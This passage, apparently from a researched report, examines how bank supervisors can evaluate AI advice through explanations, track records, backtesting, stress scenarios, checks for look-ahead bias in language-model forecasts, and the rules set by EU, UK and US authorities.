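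The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers randomised job centres rather than individual counsellors, so lasting differences between the six offices could account for part of it. The pandemic also began during the experiment. High-risk ratings may have been correct unusually often as the job market collapsed, which would have made overriding them look worse than usual. In a more stable job market, the counsellors' belief might have usefully corrected the ratings. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation cannot know in advance whether such a conflict will improve decisions or make them worse. They recommend telling people why the model might have found the pattern, and showing them afterwards whether they or the model were right, which nobody had done for these counsellors.

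### Useful disagreement

Loan officers have done better with explanations. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about applicants and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, though the size of the advantage varied between the four conditions.

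The algorithm was already very accurate, so the improvement came from correcting a small number of mistakes. Lu said in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing the rationale made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree, though they did not disagree much more often. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

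Contradictions in the algorithm's output helped evaluators disagree with it at the right time. For example, it might recommend rejecting an applicant while highlighting factors that mostly favoured the applicant. Evaluators also disagreed when the algorithm's way of deciding differed from their own, but this did not make working together more valuable. This fits the result for the employment counsellors, who disagreed because of a clash with their own beliefs. An examiner has weak grounds for rejecting a warning if its reasons are surprising, but better grounds if they do not support it.

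Explanations may also be useful only to people who have enough other information. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company in which evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination led them to rethink their judgements and notice connections in the data that they had overlooked, and it reduced gender bias. An examiner who has only summary figures on the bank may have too little to compare an explanation with.

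The form of the explanation may also matter. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 online participants decide on eight loans. The AI's prediction was wrong for three of the loans. One group worked without AI, one saw the AI's prediction, confidence and past accuracy, and four also saw an explanation in the form of similar past cases, Shapley credits, an if-then rule or counterfactuals.

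The researchers had expected Shapley credits to help most. The odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times as high with Shapley credits as without AI, and about 1.5 times as high with counterfactuals, but neither difference met the significance threshold, which the researchers had made strict because they were testing several hypotheses. A follow-up analysis suggested that counterfactuals helped mainly on the loans the AI got wrong. If so, they gave the kind of help a supervisor needs, even though participants found them harder to understand than Shapley credits. But the evidence is thin, because each group had about 48 people and the AI was wrong on only three loans.

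The same experiment shows a problem with using an AI's confidence to decide when to show explanations. On the loans the researchers chose, the AI was right in two of the four cases where its confidence was high and in three of the four where it was low. Participants were still much more likely to follow confident predictions. The researchers estimated that someone who would follow an unconfident prediction half the time would follow a confident one 77 per cent of the time.

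### People who would rather not know

All of these experiments showed people the explanation, whereas Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let participants choose whether to see it. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on real loans of $10,000, using an AI's predictions of who would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable.

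According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45 per cent chose to see explanations. Participants who earned a bonus if the loans were repaid were keener than the others to see the predictions, but more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to skip the explanation. This gap almost vanished when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, which suggests that participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

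A second experiment removed the question of fairness. An AI had labelled a loan as high-risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. The researchers then told them that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because the label was probably wrong if it was based on the gap, but should be taken seriously if it was not. But the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the researchers led them through this reasoning.

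An examiner could make the same mistake. Suppose the examiner knows that the mid-sized bank's move to a new payment system last week delayed many of its payments. Finding out whether the warning is based on late payments would then be very useful, but the examiner may feel that knowing about the new system is enough and never ask.

An examiner has no bonus that depends on loan repayment, but may have other reasons not to look at an explanation. If the explanation reveals that a warning has a weak basis and the central bank acts on the warning anyway, there is a record that someone could produce later. Chan did not test this motive, but his results suggest that making explanations available is not enough and that an authority should record whether its staff opened them.

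### What a banker's involvement adds

A person can also make AI advice more persuasive without explaining it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank to test advice on investing in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict defaults. Then 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the network's risk ratings and gave their final advice. Their final recommendations matched the network's 70 per cent of the time and were about as accurate.

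The researchers passed the resulting advice on ten loans to 130 of the bank's customers. The customers had €100 to invest in each loan and decided once before and once after receiving advice. They were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice if it came from a banker working with AI than if it came from the AI alone. For the riskier loans, the difference was 21.3 points. Customers who thought the advice came from a banker without AI followed it about as often as those who knew the banker had used AI. A further online experiment with 100 people indicated that the banker's involvement mainly increased emotional trust and did not make people expect better advice.

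Both sources were right about seven of the ten loans, so customers who followed the advice more closely earned more. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust would hurt customers if the AI were unreliable. The experiment did not vary explanations, but it is relevant to the rule that a person must approve an AI's decision. A bank may be less inclined to question an order signed by an examiner than an order issued by a machine, even if the examiner's approval did not make the order more accurate.

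### From loan officers to financial supervisors

The table compares the experiments in which people received advice that was sometimes wrong.

| Study | People who decided | Source of wrong advice | What they knew about each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | GPT-4's own mistakes | They had read the clinical case |
| Marusich and colleagues | Online participants | GPT-4o's own mistakes | A profile of the person |
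| Belton and colleagues | UK consumers | Planted by the researchers | The true profile, including facts that the algorithm had wrong or ignored |
| Wan and colleagues | Employment counsellors | The model's own mistakes | They usually registered the person face to face |
| Wang and colleagues | Loan evaluators | The algorithm's own mistakes | Limited or rich information |
| Cau and Spano | Online participants | The model's own mistakes, which the researchers made more frequent | The applicant's details |
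| Yang and colleagues | Bankers, then customers | The AI's and bankers' own mistakes | The same seven facts that the AI used |

In most of these studies, people knew roughly as much about the case as the AI did, or more, so its explanations mostly pointed to facts they already had. The AI's advantage was that it had learned from many more cases. The examiner's system, by contrast, processes payments that the examiner has never seen, so its explanation may include new facts. If it reveals that three lenders have withdrawn, it could help far more than the explanations in these experiments did. If the warning depends on a category that has no name, little can be learned from these experiments. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves are a closer comparison, and they learned from examples.

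Examiners also have information that their system lacks, from visiting banks and talking to the banks' managers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses. They found that loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when they collected and used more such "soft" information. An explanation could help an examiner see whether the system has already taken this information into account.

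Consumers are poor stand-ins for examiners in most respects. They have no training in credit risk, and the participants in the UK experiment could not ask colleagues or demand more documents. Examiners might notice an absurd rule that consumers missed. But checking whether a rule was followed is part of an examiner's job, so that habit could be stronger in examiners than in consumers. Auditors would be the obvious group to test.

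Loan officers are more like examiners, because both make professional judgements with real consequences. But loan officers see many similar applications and eventually find out which borrowers repaid. Examiners rarely get such clear feedback, so in that respect they are more like the counsellors. In a crisis, they may also be as unsure as the medical students who were swayed most by explanations.

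None of these experiments tested bank examiners or auditors. A central bank could test its own staff by giving them old warnings whose outcomes it knows, with explanations for only some examiners. It would have to decide how many of the warnings should be wrong. If three in five are wrong, as in the UK experiment, examiners will be more suspicious than they are at work. If one in 20 is wrong, 20 examiners who each judge 50 warnings will see a wrong one only 50 times in total, half of them with an explanation. With so few cases, one group could easily catch 20 per cent more of the errors than the other by chance.

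## Judging AI advice by its results

A central bank that gets little help from explanations can instead check how often the system has been right. The best evidence that this can work comes from hurricane forecasting. In October 2026, conventional weather models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the center had kept its forecasts close to the AI model's from the beginning. The model learned from thousands of past storms and does not solve the equations of the atmosphere. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says that not knowing why the model is right makes meteorologists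 "a little uncomfortable".

They followed it because of its record. The centre issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025, with predicted positions up to five days ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared these with where the storms went and calculated

skill = 100 × (B − F) / B

Here F is the forecast's error and B is the error of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. If the baseline misses by 100 miles and the forecast by 28, the skill is 72 per cent, which the official forecasts achieved two days ahead. Up to three days ahead, the DeepMind model did slightly better than the official forecasts. In *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), the centre's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, cautions that performance over a whole season matters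 more than success with one storm.

Durán (2025) defends this kind of trust philosophically in *Beyond transparency*, arguing that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs. Under a similar position in medicine, which *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls the "Validation View," a tool needs less explanation the more accurate and reliable it is. A track record also has an advantage over the explanations that language models write, because a system cannot improve its record by sounding plausible.

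Doctors disagree about how far AI advice can be judged by its results. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus. One objection to relying on results concerns a system that outperformed eye specialists during training but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that users can anticipate such failures by comparing their own cases with the training data. For this, users need to know how developers built the system, but they don't need an explanation of its outputs. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* counters that complex tools fail in ways their users need to control, which is why only specialists may operate radiography machines.

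Durán wants evidence of sound methods and expert scrutiny as well as accuracy. He discusses a network that scored about 95 per cent at separating photographs of convicted or wanted people from photographs of others, and denies that this score justifies believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face.

### Counting breaches

Backtesting means comparing a model's predictions for past periods with what happened. Banks backtest the models that measure their trading risk. Suppose a model predicts, at 99 per cent confidence, that a bank will lose no more than €10 million tomorrow. A larger loss would be a breach. If the model is accurate, breaches will occur on about one day in 100, or about 2.5 times in a year of 250 trading days.

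The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* sorts models into three zones by their number of breaches in a year: green for up to four, amber (originally called yellow) for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The multiplier used to set the bank's capital requirement is 1.5 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and is 2 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model.

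The table gives the chance that a model falls in each zone, calculated from the probabilities in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Actual chance of a breach each day | Expected breaches | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | Below 0.1% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
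| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

The test rarely penalises a good model and usually detects a very bad one, but 44 per cent of the time it gives a green result to a model with twice as many breaches as it should have. A longer record would make such a model easier to tell from a good one, although some of the data would come from an older and perhaps different market. The count also ignores the size of the losses, so a model with two breaches in a year is in the green zone even if one of them ruins the bank.

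The Basel rules require banks to count breaches and explain each one. Another test compares the daily profits and losses that the risk model calculates for each trading desk with those from the bank's full pricing systems. A poor match suggests the model leaves out something that affects the desk's profits.

### Five hundred defaults and 28 crises

A trading model gets a result every day, while an adviser on banking crises may wait decades. Suppose that two advisers each catch 70 per cent of the cases they should. One has a record of 500 loan defaults. The other has a record of 28 banking crises, roughly what 30 countries yield in 40 years at Danielsson and Uthemann's rate of one crisis year in 43. For a share p of n independent cases, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

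margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

This comes to 4 percentage points for the defaults and 17 for the crises. In the long run, the loan adviser probably catches between 66 and 74 per cent of defaults, but the crisis adviser could catch anywhere from 53 to 87 per cent of crises. A crisis adviser that caught 80 per cent would have only about three more successes in its record, and that difference could easily be luck.

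The true margin is even wider because crises cluster. In 2008, one shock hit many countries, and an adviser that recognised it in one country would probably have recognised it in others. If the 28 crises came in seven groups of four, and the adviser caught either all or none of each group, the record would count as only seven independent cases, and the margin would be about 34 points.

The frequency of crises depends on the countries studied and the definition of a crisis. *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) uses a dataset with 69 crises in 990 country-years, or about one in 14. At that rate, the same 30 countries would have 84 crises, and the margin would be 10 points before allowing for clustering.

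False alarms are easier to measure because there are many calm years. If the crisis adviser gave a false alarm in 10 per cent of the 1,172 calm country-years, its record would contain 117 false warnings and about 20 correct ones. An authority could therefore know the adviser's false-alarm rate fairly precisely and still have little idea how many crises it would miss.

Single banks fail more often than whole banking systems, so warnings about them can be checked against more results. *Failing Banks* (2025) finds that weak fundamentals, such as poor figures in a bank's accounts, predict individual failures about as well during major crises as at other times. Its forecasts, based only on earlier years, also explained 40 per cent of the variation in the overall failure rate. The examiner's warning about the mid-sized bank is therefore easier to test than a forecast of a national crisis. The system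 needs a record on enough banks, however, and Triepels and Heuver had only ten.

### When the rules or the model change

A long record is useful only if the future resembles it. Danielsson and Uthemann give two reasons why it may not in finance. The first is the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people adapt their decisions when policy changes, so relationships measured under the old policy may no longer hold. For example, a network that has learned to treat overnight borrowing from the central bank as a sign of trouble will make mistakes once the central bank encourages every bank to borrow.

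Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. Suppose that 80 of the last 100 troubled banks made their large payments late in the day, and examiners start to inspect any bank that does so. A troubled bank can avoid inspection by making those payments in the morning and delaying others. If half of the troubled banks that would have paid late do this, examiners will catch only 40 troubled banks in 100, although the banks are no healthier. Hurricane forecasts avoid this problem because hurricanes do not respond to them. Backtesting on data from before the inspections cannot reveal the problem.

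The AI system giving the advice may change too. Developers update AI weather models every few months or even weeks. The latest version of DeepMind's is WeatherNext 3, so part of the record that forecasters trusted during Isaias may come from earlier versions. When a bank replaces its model, the old model's results may not show how well the new one works either. The new version can be run on old data, but for a language model this creates another problem.

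### Answers the model has already seen

A language model asked to forecast the events of 2008 may have read about them in training. Economists call the resulting distortion look-ahead bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured it with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta whose training data end in December 2023. They gave the model a company's name and a date, with no news, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure of recall is

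LAP = P(up) + P(down)

where each P is the probability that the model gives to that answer. LAP stands for lookahead propensity, and a value near 1 means that the model commits itself to an answer with nothing but memory to go on. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318 per cent after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

Gao and colleagues then had the model judge 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good or bad for a company's shares. Its judgements predicted the next day's returns, and a rise of one standard deviation in LAP strengthened the prediction by about 32 per cent of its average effect. For 2024, after the training data end, the model recalled almost nothing, and the statistical link between recall and accuracy disappeared. The test can show that memory has improved a forecast but not by how much, so an authority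 cannot use it to subtract the bias from a good result.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, came closer to measuring its size. They trained twelve small language models from scratch, each with a different annual cut-off from 2013 to 2024, and had them judge 61,290 headlines. When the model's training data ended before the year of the headline, a one-standard-deviation improvement in its verdict was associated with a 0.283 percentage point higher return the next day. When the 2024 model judged all the headlines, the figure was 0.330 points, and the Sharpe ratio of a trading strategy based on the verdicts rose from 3.20 to 3.65. Most of the predictive power in this case therefore did not depend on training on later data, though a much larger model might memorise more.

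The performance of complete trading systems fell far more. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five that used GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The systems' total returns were 50 to 72 per cent lower in six months of 2024 than in six months of 2021, although the market rose by almost the same amount in both periods. The model's memory of 2021 may not explain the whole drop, because the two periods could differ in other ways.

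Telling a model to ignore what happened later does not reliably work. Gao and colleagues cite research in which neither such instructions nor hiding names stopped models from recalling past values. Testing models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet avoids this problem. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had four language models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour until the official figures came out. Over six months, the best model, GPT-5, matched the consensus of professional economists on a combined score that gave more weight to indicators that move share prices.

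Waiting for results to judge a model's forecasts works for inflation or employment, which have a new official figure every month. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) points out that even here, too few figures have appeared since the models' release to judge their forecasts with confidence. Banking crises are too rare for this approach. If each country has one crisis year in 43, 30 countries together average 0.7 crises a year, so there might be no crisis to test a model on if its developer replaces it after a year.

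### Warnings that change the outcome

Even a live test has a flaw if someone acts on the forecasts. Suppose a system warns about 100 banks, 90 of which would fail if nobody intervened. The central bank lends to all 100 and saves 60 of the 90. Only 30 fail, so the system seems to have been right 30 per cent of the time. A leaked warning can also start a run that makes a sound bank fail, and the mistaken warning then looks correct.

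Lenders have a milder version of this problem. An applicant whom the model rejects never gets the loan, so the lender cannot tell how many rejected applicants would have repaid. It could approve a few of them at random to find out. A central bank cannot reasonably let banks fail at random, but it could randomise a less harmful choice, such as which of the flagged banks get an extra inspection first. It could also record a new system's warnings for a year without showing them to examiners. The examiners' reactions to the warnings would then not affect the outcomes, but they also could not act on a warning that might have saved a bank.

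Danielsson and Uthemann note that if the authorities had foreseen a crisis, they would have taken precautions and avoided it. Recorded crises are therefore mostly ones that surprised people, and an adviser trained on them learns little about the dangers that supervisors recognised and dealt with in time.

### What supervisors can test from outside

Several checks can make up for part of what the record lacks, and none of them needs access to the system's internal world model.

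One option is to run a challenger, a second model that makes the same predictions by a different method. The baseline in the hurricane scores is an example, since it shows whether the complicated model adds anything. In banking, the complicated model sometimes adds nothing. *Does Machine Learning Help us Predict Banking Crises?* compares early-warning models on 45 years of data from advanced economies. The machine-learning models often fitted past crises very closely, but logistic regression predicted later ones better. Dongsheng Bei of the Bank of Beijing also reports that simpler models can match or surpass deep learning at this task, though machine learning has done better on other datasets. A challenger can expose a model that has memorised its training period, and can identify cases to investigate because the two models disagree. If both models depend on the same false returns from a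 bank, they will make the same mistake and the comparison won't reveal it.

Comparing the answers of systems from several vendors offers a similar check. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) used models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to classify 19,963 episodes from old newspapers, and settled disagreements by majority vote. As with Brunnermeier's AI checkers, this helps only if the systems make different mistakes. An authority can measure that if it has enough cases. If two systems each miss 150 of 500 defaults and their mistakes are unrelated, about 45 of the missed defaults should be the same. If 120 are the same, the second system adds little. With 28 crises, each system would miss about eight at the same rate, far too few to tell whether their mistakes are related.

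Hurricane forecasters also blend their models. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one forecast to the next. One of the best blends weights each model by its past performance and corrects its known biases. A central bank could blend its models this way for routine forecasts, but for crises it would have to base the weights on the same 28 cases.

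Simulated stress scenarios can test a system on situations that are not in the record. An examiner could remove three large lenders from a bank's data, or add a sudden jump in withdrawals, and see whether the system's estimate of risk rises. A lower estimate would be absurd, even with no real outcome to compare it with. Li, Zeng and colleagues used altered data to look for memorisation, for example by removing important news or replacing a share's price history with a random one. The five trading systems kept the same prediction in 69 to 82 per cent of cases. Some of the changes may not have justified a new prediction, but such high figures suggest that the systems made little use of their inputs. A scenario can show that a system ignores relevant information or reacts wildly to a trivial change. It cannot show that the system would be right in a real crisis, because the scenario's designers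 decide how the simulated banks and depositors behave.

Finally, supervisors can check the system's stated confidence against outcomes. If it gives each of a group of banks a 90 per cent chance of getting into trouble, about 90 per cent of them should do so. Cangialosi and colleagues apply this check to the hurricane centre's forecasts of whether a storm will form. The two-day forecasts were generally accurate by this measure, but when the seven-day forecasts gave a low probability, it tended to be too low.

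The check can expose overconfidence, which matters especially for language models. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) finds that these models forecast worse when they confidently misremember related facts than when they do not remember them at all. But the check needs many forecasts. If only 70 per cent of a system's "90 per cent" warnings come true in the long run, there is still a 15 per cent chance that at least nine of the first ten will. A useless system can also pass. One that gave every country a 2.3 per cent chance of a crisis every year would match the long-run frequency of one in 43 but would never warn of a crisis.

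## What rules require and what firms and supervisors report

A bank or a financial supervisor can run most of these outside checks and still be unable to explain a single output. Whether the law accepts that depends on the country and on who asks for the reasons. Banks and authorities do not always agree on what an explanation should contain.

### What banks think authorities want to know

Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities about AI in consumer credit, credit risk models and money laundering detection. The interviews included a list of ten kinds of information an explanation might contain, from the data behind a system to the names of the people accountable for it. The authorities marked the kinds they needed, and the banks marked the kinds they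 thought the authorities needed.

The authorities wanted all ten items in every case. Two of the five lists that the banks filled in included all or nearly all of them. The other three had six, six and four items, and all three left out the reasons for a particular outcome, which the examiner lacks. Kuiper and colleagues conclude that the banks saw explainability as a requirement on the model alone, whereas the authorities also wanted to know about the organisation around it, such as who is responsible for data quality. That doesn't explain why three lists left out the reasons for an outcome, which concern the model more directly than most of the other items. The bank staff may just have known less about the law, as the researchers acknowledge, and five lists is a very small sample.

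The interviews also show how uncertainty about the rules kept models simple. A bank had to run a new credit risk model in the background for at least three years before the authority would approve it. The authorities said that in principle they did not forbid any type of AI. But banks hesitated to develop complex models because they did not know what the authorities would accept, and the authorities were waiting to see such models before deciding. By contrast, banks had already moved to more advanced models for detecting money laundering, where one authority accepted any kind of AI that a bank could explain to its own staff and to the authority. One bank gave its investigators Shapley credits with each flagged transaction. The workings of another system, which rated mortgages, were deliberately hidden from the employees who used it so that they could not game it.

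### How well firms understand the AI they use

Surveys cover far more firms, but they rely on the firms' assessments of themselves. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46 per cent said they partially understood their AI technologies and 34 per cent said they understood them completely. Of the firms already using AI, 81 per cent used some method of explaining it, and 64 per cent used Shapley credits. Some firms therefore seem to use explanation methods without claiming to understand their systems completely.

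The two authorities published their next survey in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for the systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did so for systems from outside suppliers. Those suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly material, so most of firms' important AI is now of the type they understand less well.

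It is hard to say whether understanding has improved since 2024, because the wording of the results differs. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the mix of respondents changed and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 of the 196 firms. Most firms with AI agents used them to support decisions that people made and carried out, as in the examiner's situation, and only 2 per cent reported agents with broad autonomy.

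IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 63 per cent were willing to use a black-box model if it outperformed one they could explain. The question was hypothetical, and the survey came from Microsoft, FT Longitude and the software company SAS, which has a commercial interest in showing that banks need better controls. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records a similar view from firms that spoke to the UK authorities in late 2025. Several participants said that validating a model by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs was no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

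### Duties that imply an explanation

Most rules on models do not mention explainability, but many would be difficult to meet without it. In *Managing explanations* (2025), the Financial Stability Institute, the part of BIS that works with financial supervisors, examined guidelines from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. It identified several duties of this kind:

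- Directors and senior managers need to understand a model well enough to challenge it.
- The documentation has to set out the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations.
- Validators who did not build the model must judge whether it is conceptually sound.
- Staff who use the model should be able to question its assumptions when an output does not seem to make sense. This came from US guidance of 2011, which the authorities have since replaced.

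The last duty fits the examiner's situation closely. Someone would have to know the payment network's assumptions before questioning them, but nobody wrote them down because they arose during training.

Complex models raise other problems under these rules. A language model picks each word partly at random, so a validator who repeats a test may get a different result. Banks must follow set procedures when they change a model, but it is unclear what counts as a change if a system updates itself on new data. Rules for calculating capital can also require results to be "plausible and intuitive". The institute cites two Dutch authorities, which pointed out that AI can produce an estimate that is not intuitive but turns out to be better. A bank that applied this rule strictly would have to reject such an estimate.

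The guidelines also ask banks to manage riskier models more strictly, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to be rated high-risk. Under the guidelines, explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it, which the institute calls somewhat ironic.

Explanation methods such as Shapley credits can help, but the institute warns that their results may be unfaithful, may change drastically when the data change slightly, and may be plausible but misleading. There is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. The institute also cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so the supervisor who has to approve a network could be unable to understand it even if it were perfectly documented.

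### Trading explainability for performance

BIS suggests that authorities may need to accept a trade-off between explainability and performance and let banks use some models that they cannot fully explain, provided that banks properly assess and manage the risks. According to CDBF, a Swiss legal publication, the amount of explanation needed would depend on how critical the use is and how complex the model is. A chatbot for internal use would need less than a system that affects customers.

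Authorities could restrict complex AI to certain types of risk, or apply an output floor, in models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. The Basel rules already contain such a floor. Once it is fully in force, a bank's own models may not bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what a standard method gives.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard method and €55 billion under its AI model. At the basic minimum of 8 per cent, the bank would need €4.4 billion of capital under the model. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to €72.5 billion and its required capital to €5.8 billion. If the correct figure for the assets was €90 billion, the bank should have €7.2 billion of capital. The floor has then halved the shortfall from €2.8 billion to €1.4 billion, even though nobody knows what was wrong with the model.

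A floor works because errors in one direction are much more dangerous for the public than errors in the other. The warning about the mid-sized bank has no safer direction, because the central bank might start runs at sound banks if it rounded every warning up and would miss failures if it rounded them down.

Trading explanation for performance also requires evidence that the opaque model performs better. A lender with hundreds of defaults on record can produce that evidence, but an authority with 28 banking crises on record mostly can't. In at least one comparison, a simple regression predicted crises better than machine learning did.

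The institute describes guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors under which an insurer could use complex AI only to challenge and refine a traditional model. A central bank following the same approach would take its official estimate from an explainable early-warning model, and examiners would use the payment network to decide where to look again. The estimate would be somewhat less accurate if the network is the better model, but the central bank could explain the figure it acted on.

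### The US guidance of April 2026

US regulators have moved towards fewer detailed requirements. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on model risk (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve). The guidance replaced that of 2011, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

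Under the new guidance, validation should still examine a model's design, compare its outputs with actual results and continue after the model is in use. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. According to the accounting firm KPMG, they can criticize a bank if its poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a breach of the law. The regulators expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusual exposure to models.

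The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. A bank that replaced a conventional network with a chatbot would therefore be using a system that is harder to validate and that the guidance does not cover. The guidance, as quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, leaves the bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. This is a large gap if US banks resemble the firms in the latest UK survey, where generative AI made up 56 per cent of reported systems.

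The regulators announced in April that they planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including the two excluded kinds, but such a request would not itself create a standard.

### Credit scoring and the right to an explanation

EU law is more demanding, at least where the decision is about a person. Under the AI Act, a system that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Its provider must design it so that lenders can interpret its output and use it properly, and must supply technical documentation and automatic logging. Lenders must assign competent people to oversee the system. Under the Act, these people should be able to recognise their own tendency to rely on the system too much, and to override it. An amendment has postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

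The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, including some refusals of credit. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's finances inadequate.

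The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. In AI terms, the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible story written afterwards by a chatbot would not be enough. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough either, because the explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

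That is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can compute without understanding what its model represents. Such an explanation may not help the applicant find a mistake. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, people who saw the factors an algorithm used became worse at noticing that its logic was wrong.

Dun & Bradstreet also could not withhold an explanation solely because it had a duty to keep its methods confidential. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The customer may therefore never see the full method, but the company cannot decide this alone.

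An earlier ruling, about the German credit bureau SCHUFA in 2023, had widened what counts as an automated decision. The court held that producing a score is itself one if a lender relies heavily on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. The ruling is the legal counterpart of Danielsson and Uthemann's shadow decision-maker, because it treats the adviser's output as the decision when the person who signs merely follows it. The AI Act goes further and gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions by a lender, even if a person took part in them.

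These rights belong to people and not to companies, so the mid-sized bank could not use them to demand reasons from a central bank.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority asks for less. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the regulator accepts that firms may be unable to explain a complex system in technical detail, but it wants customers to know when a firm is using AI, what part the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. This information may not tell a customer why a bank refused them a loan.

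### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor who can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs can still find out a good deal. Pairs of loan applications that differ in one fact can reveal a hidden preference, and a stress scenario can show that a system ignores important information. The auditor can also put a limit on how often the system fails. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent tests, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

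p ≈ 3 / n

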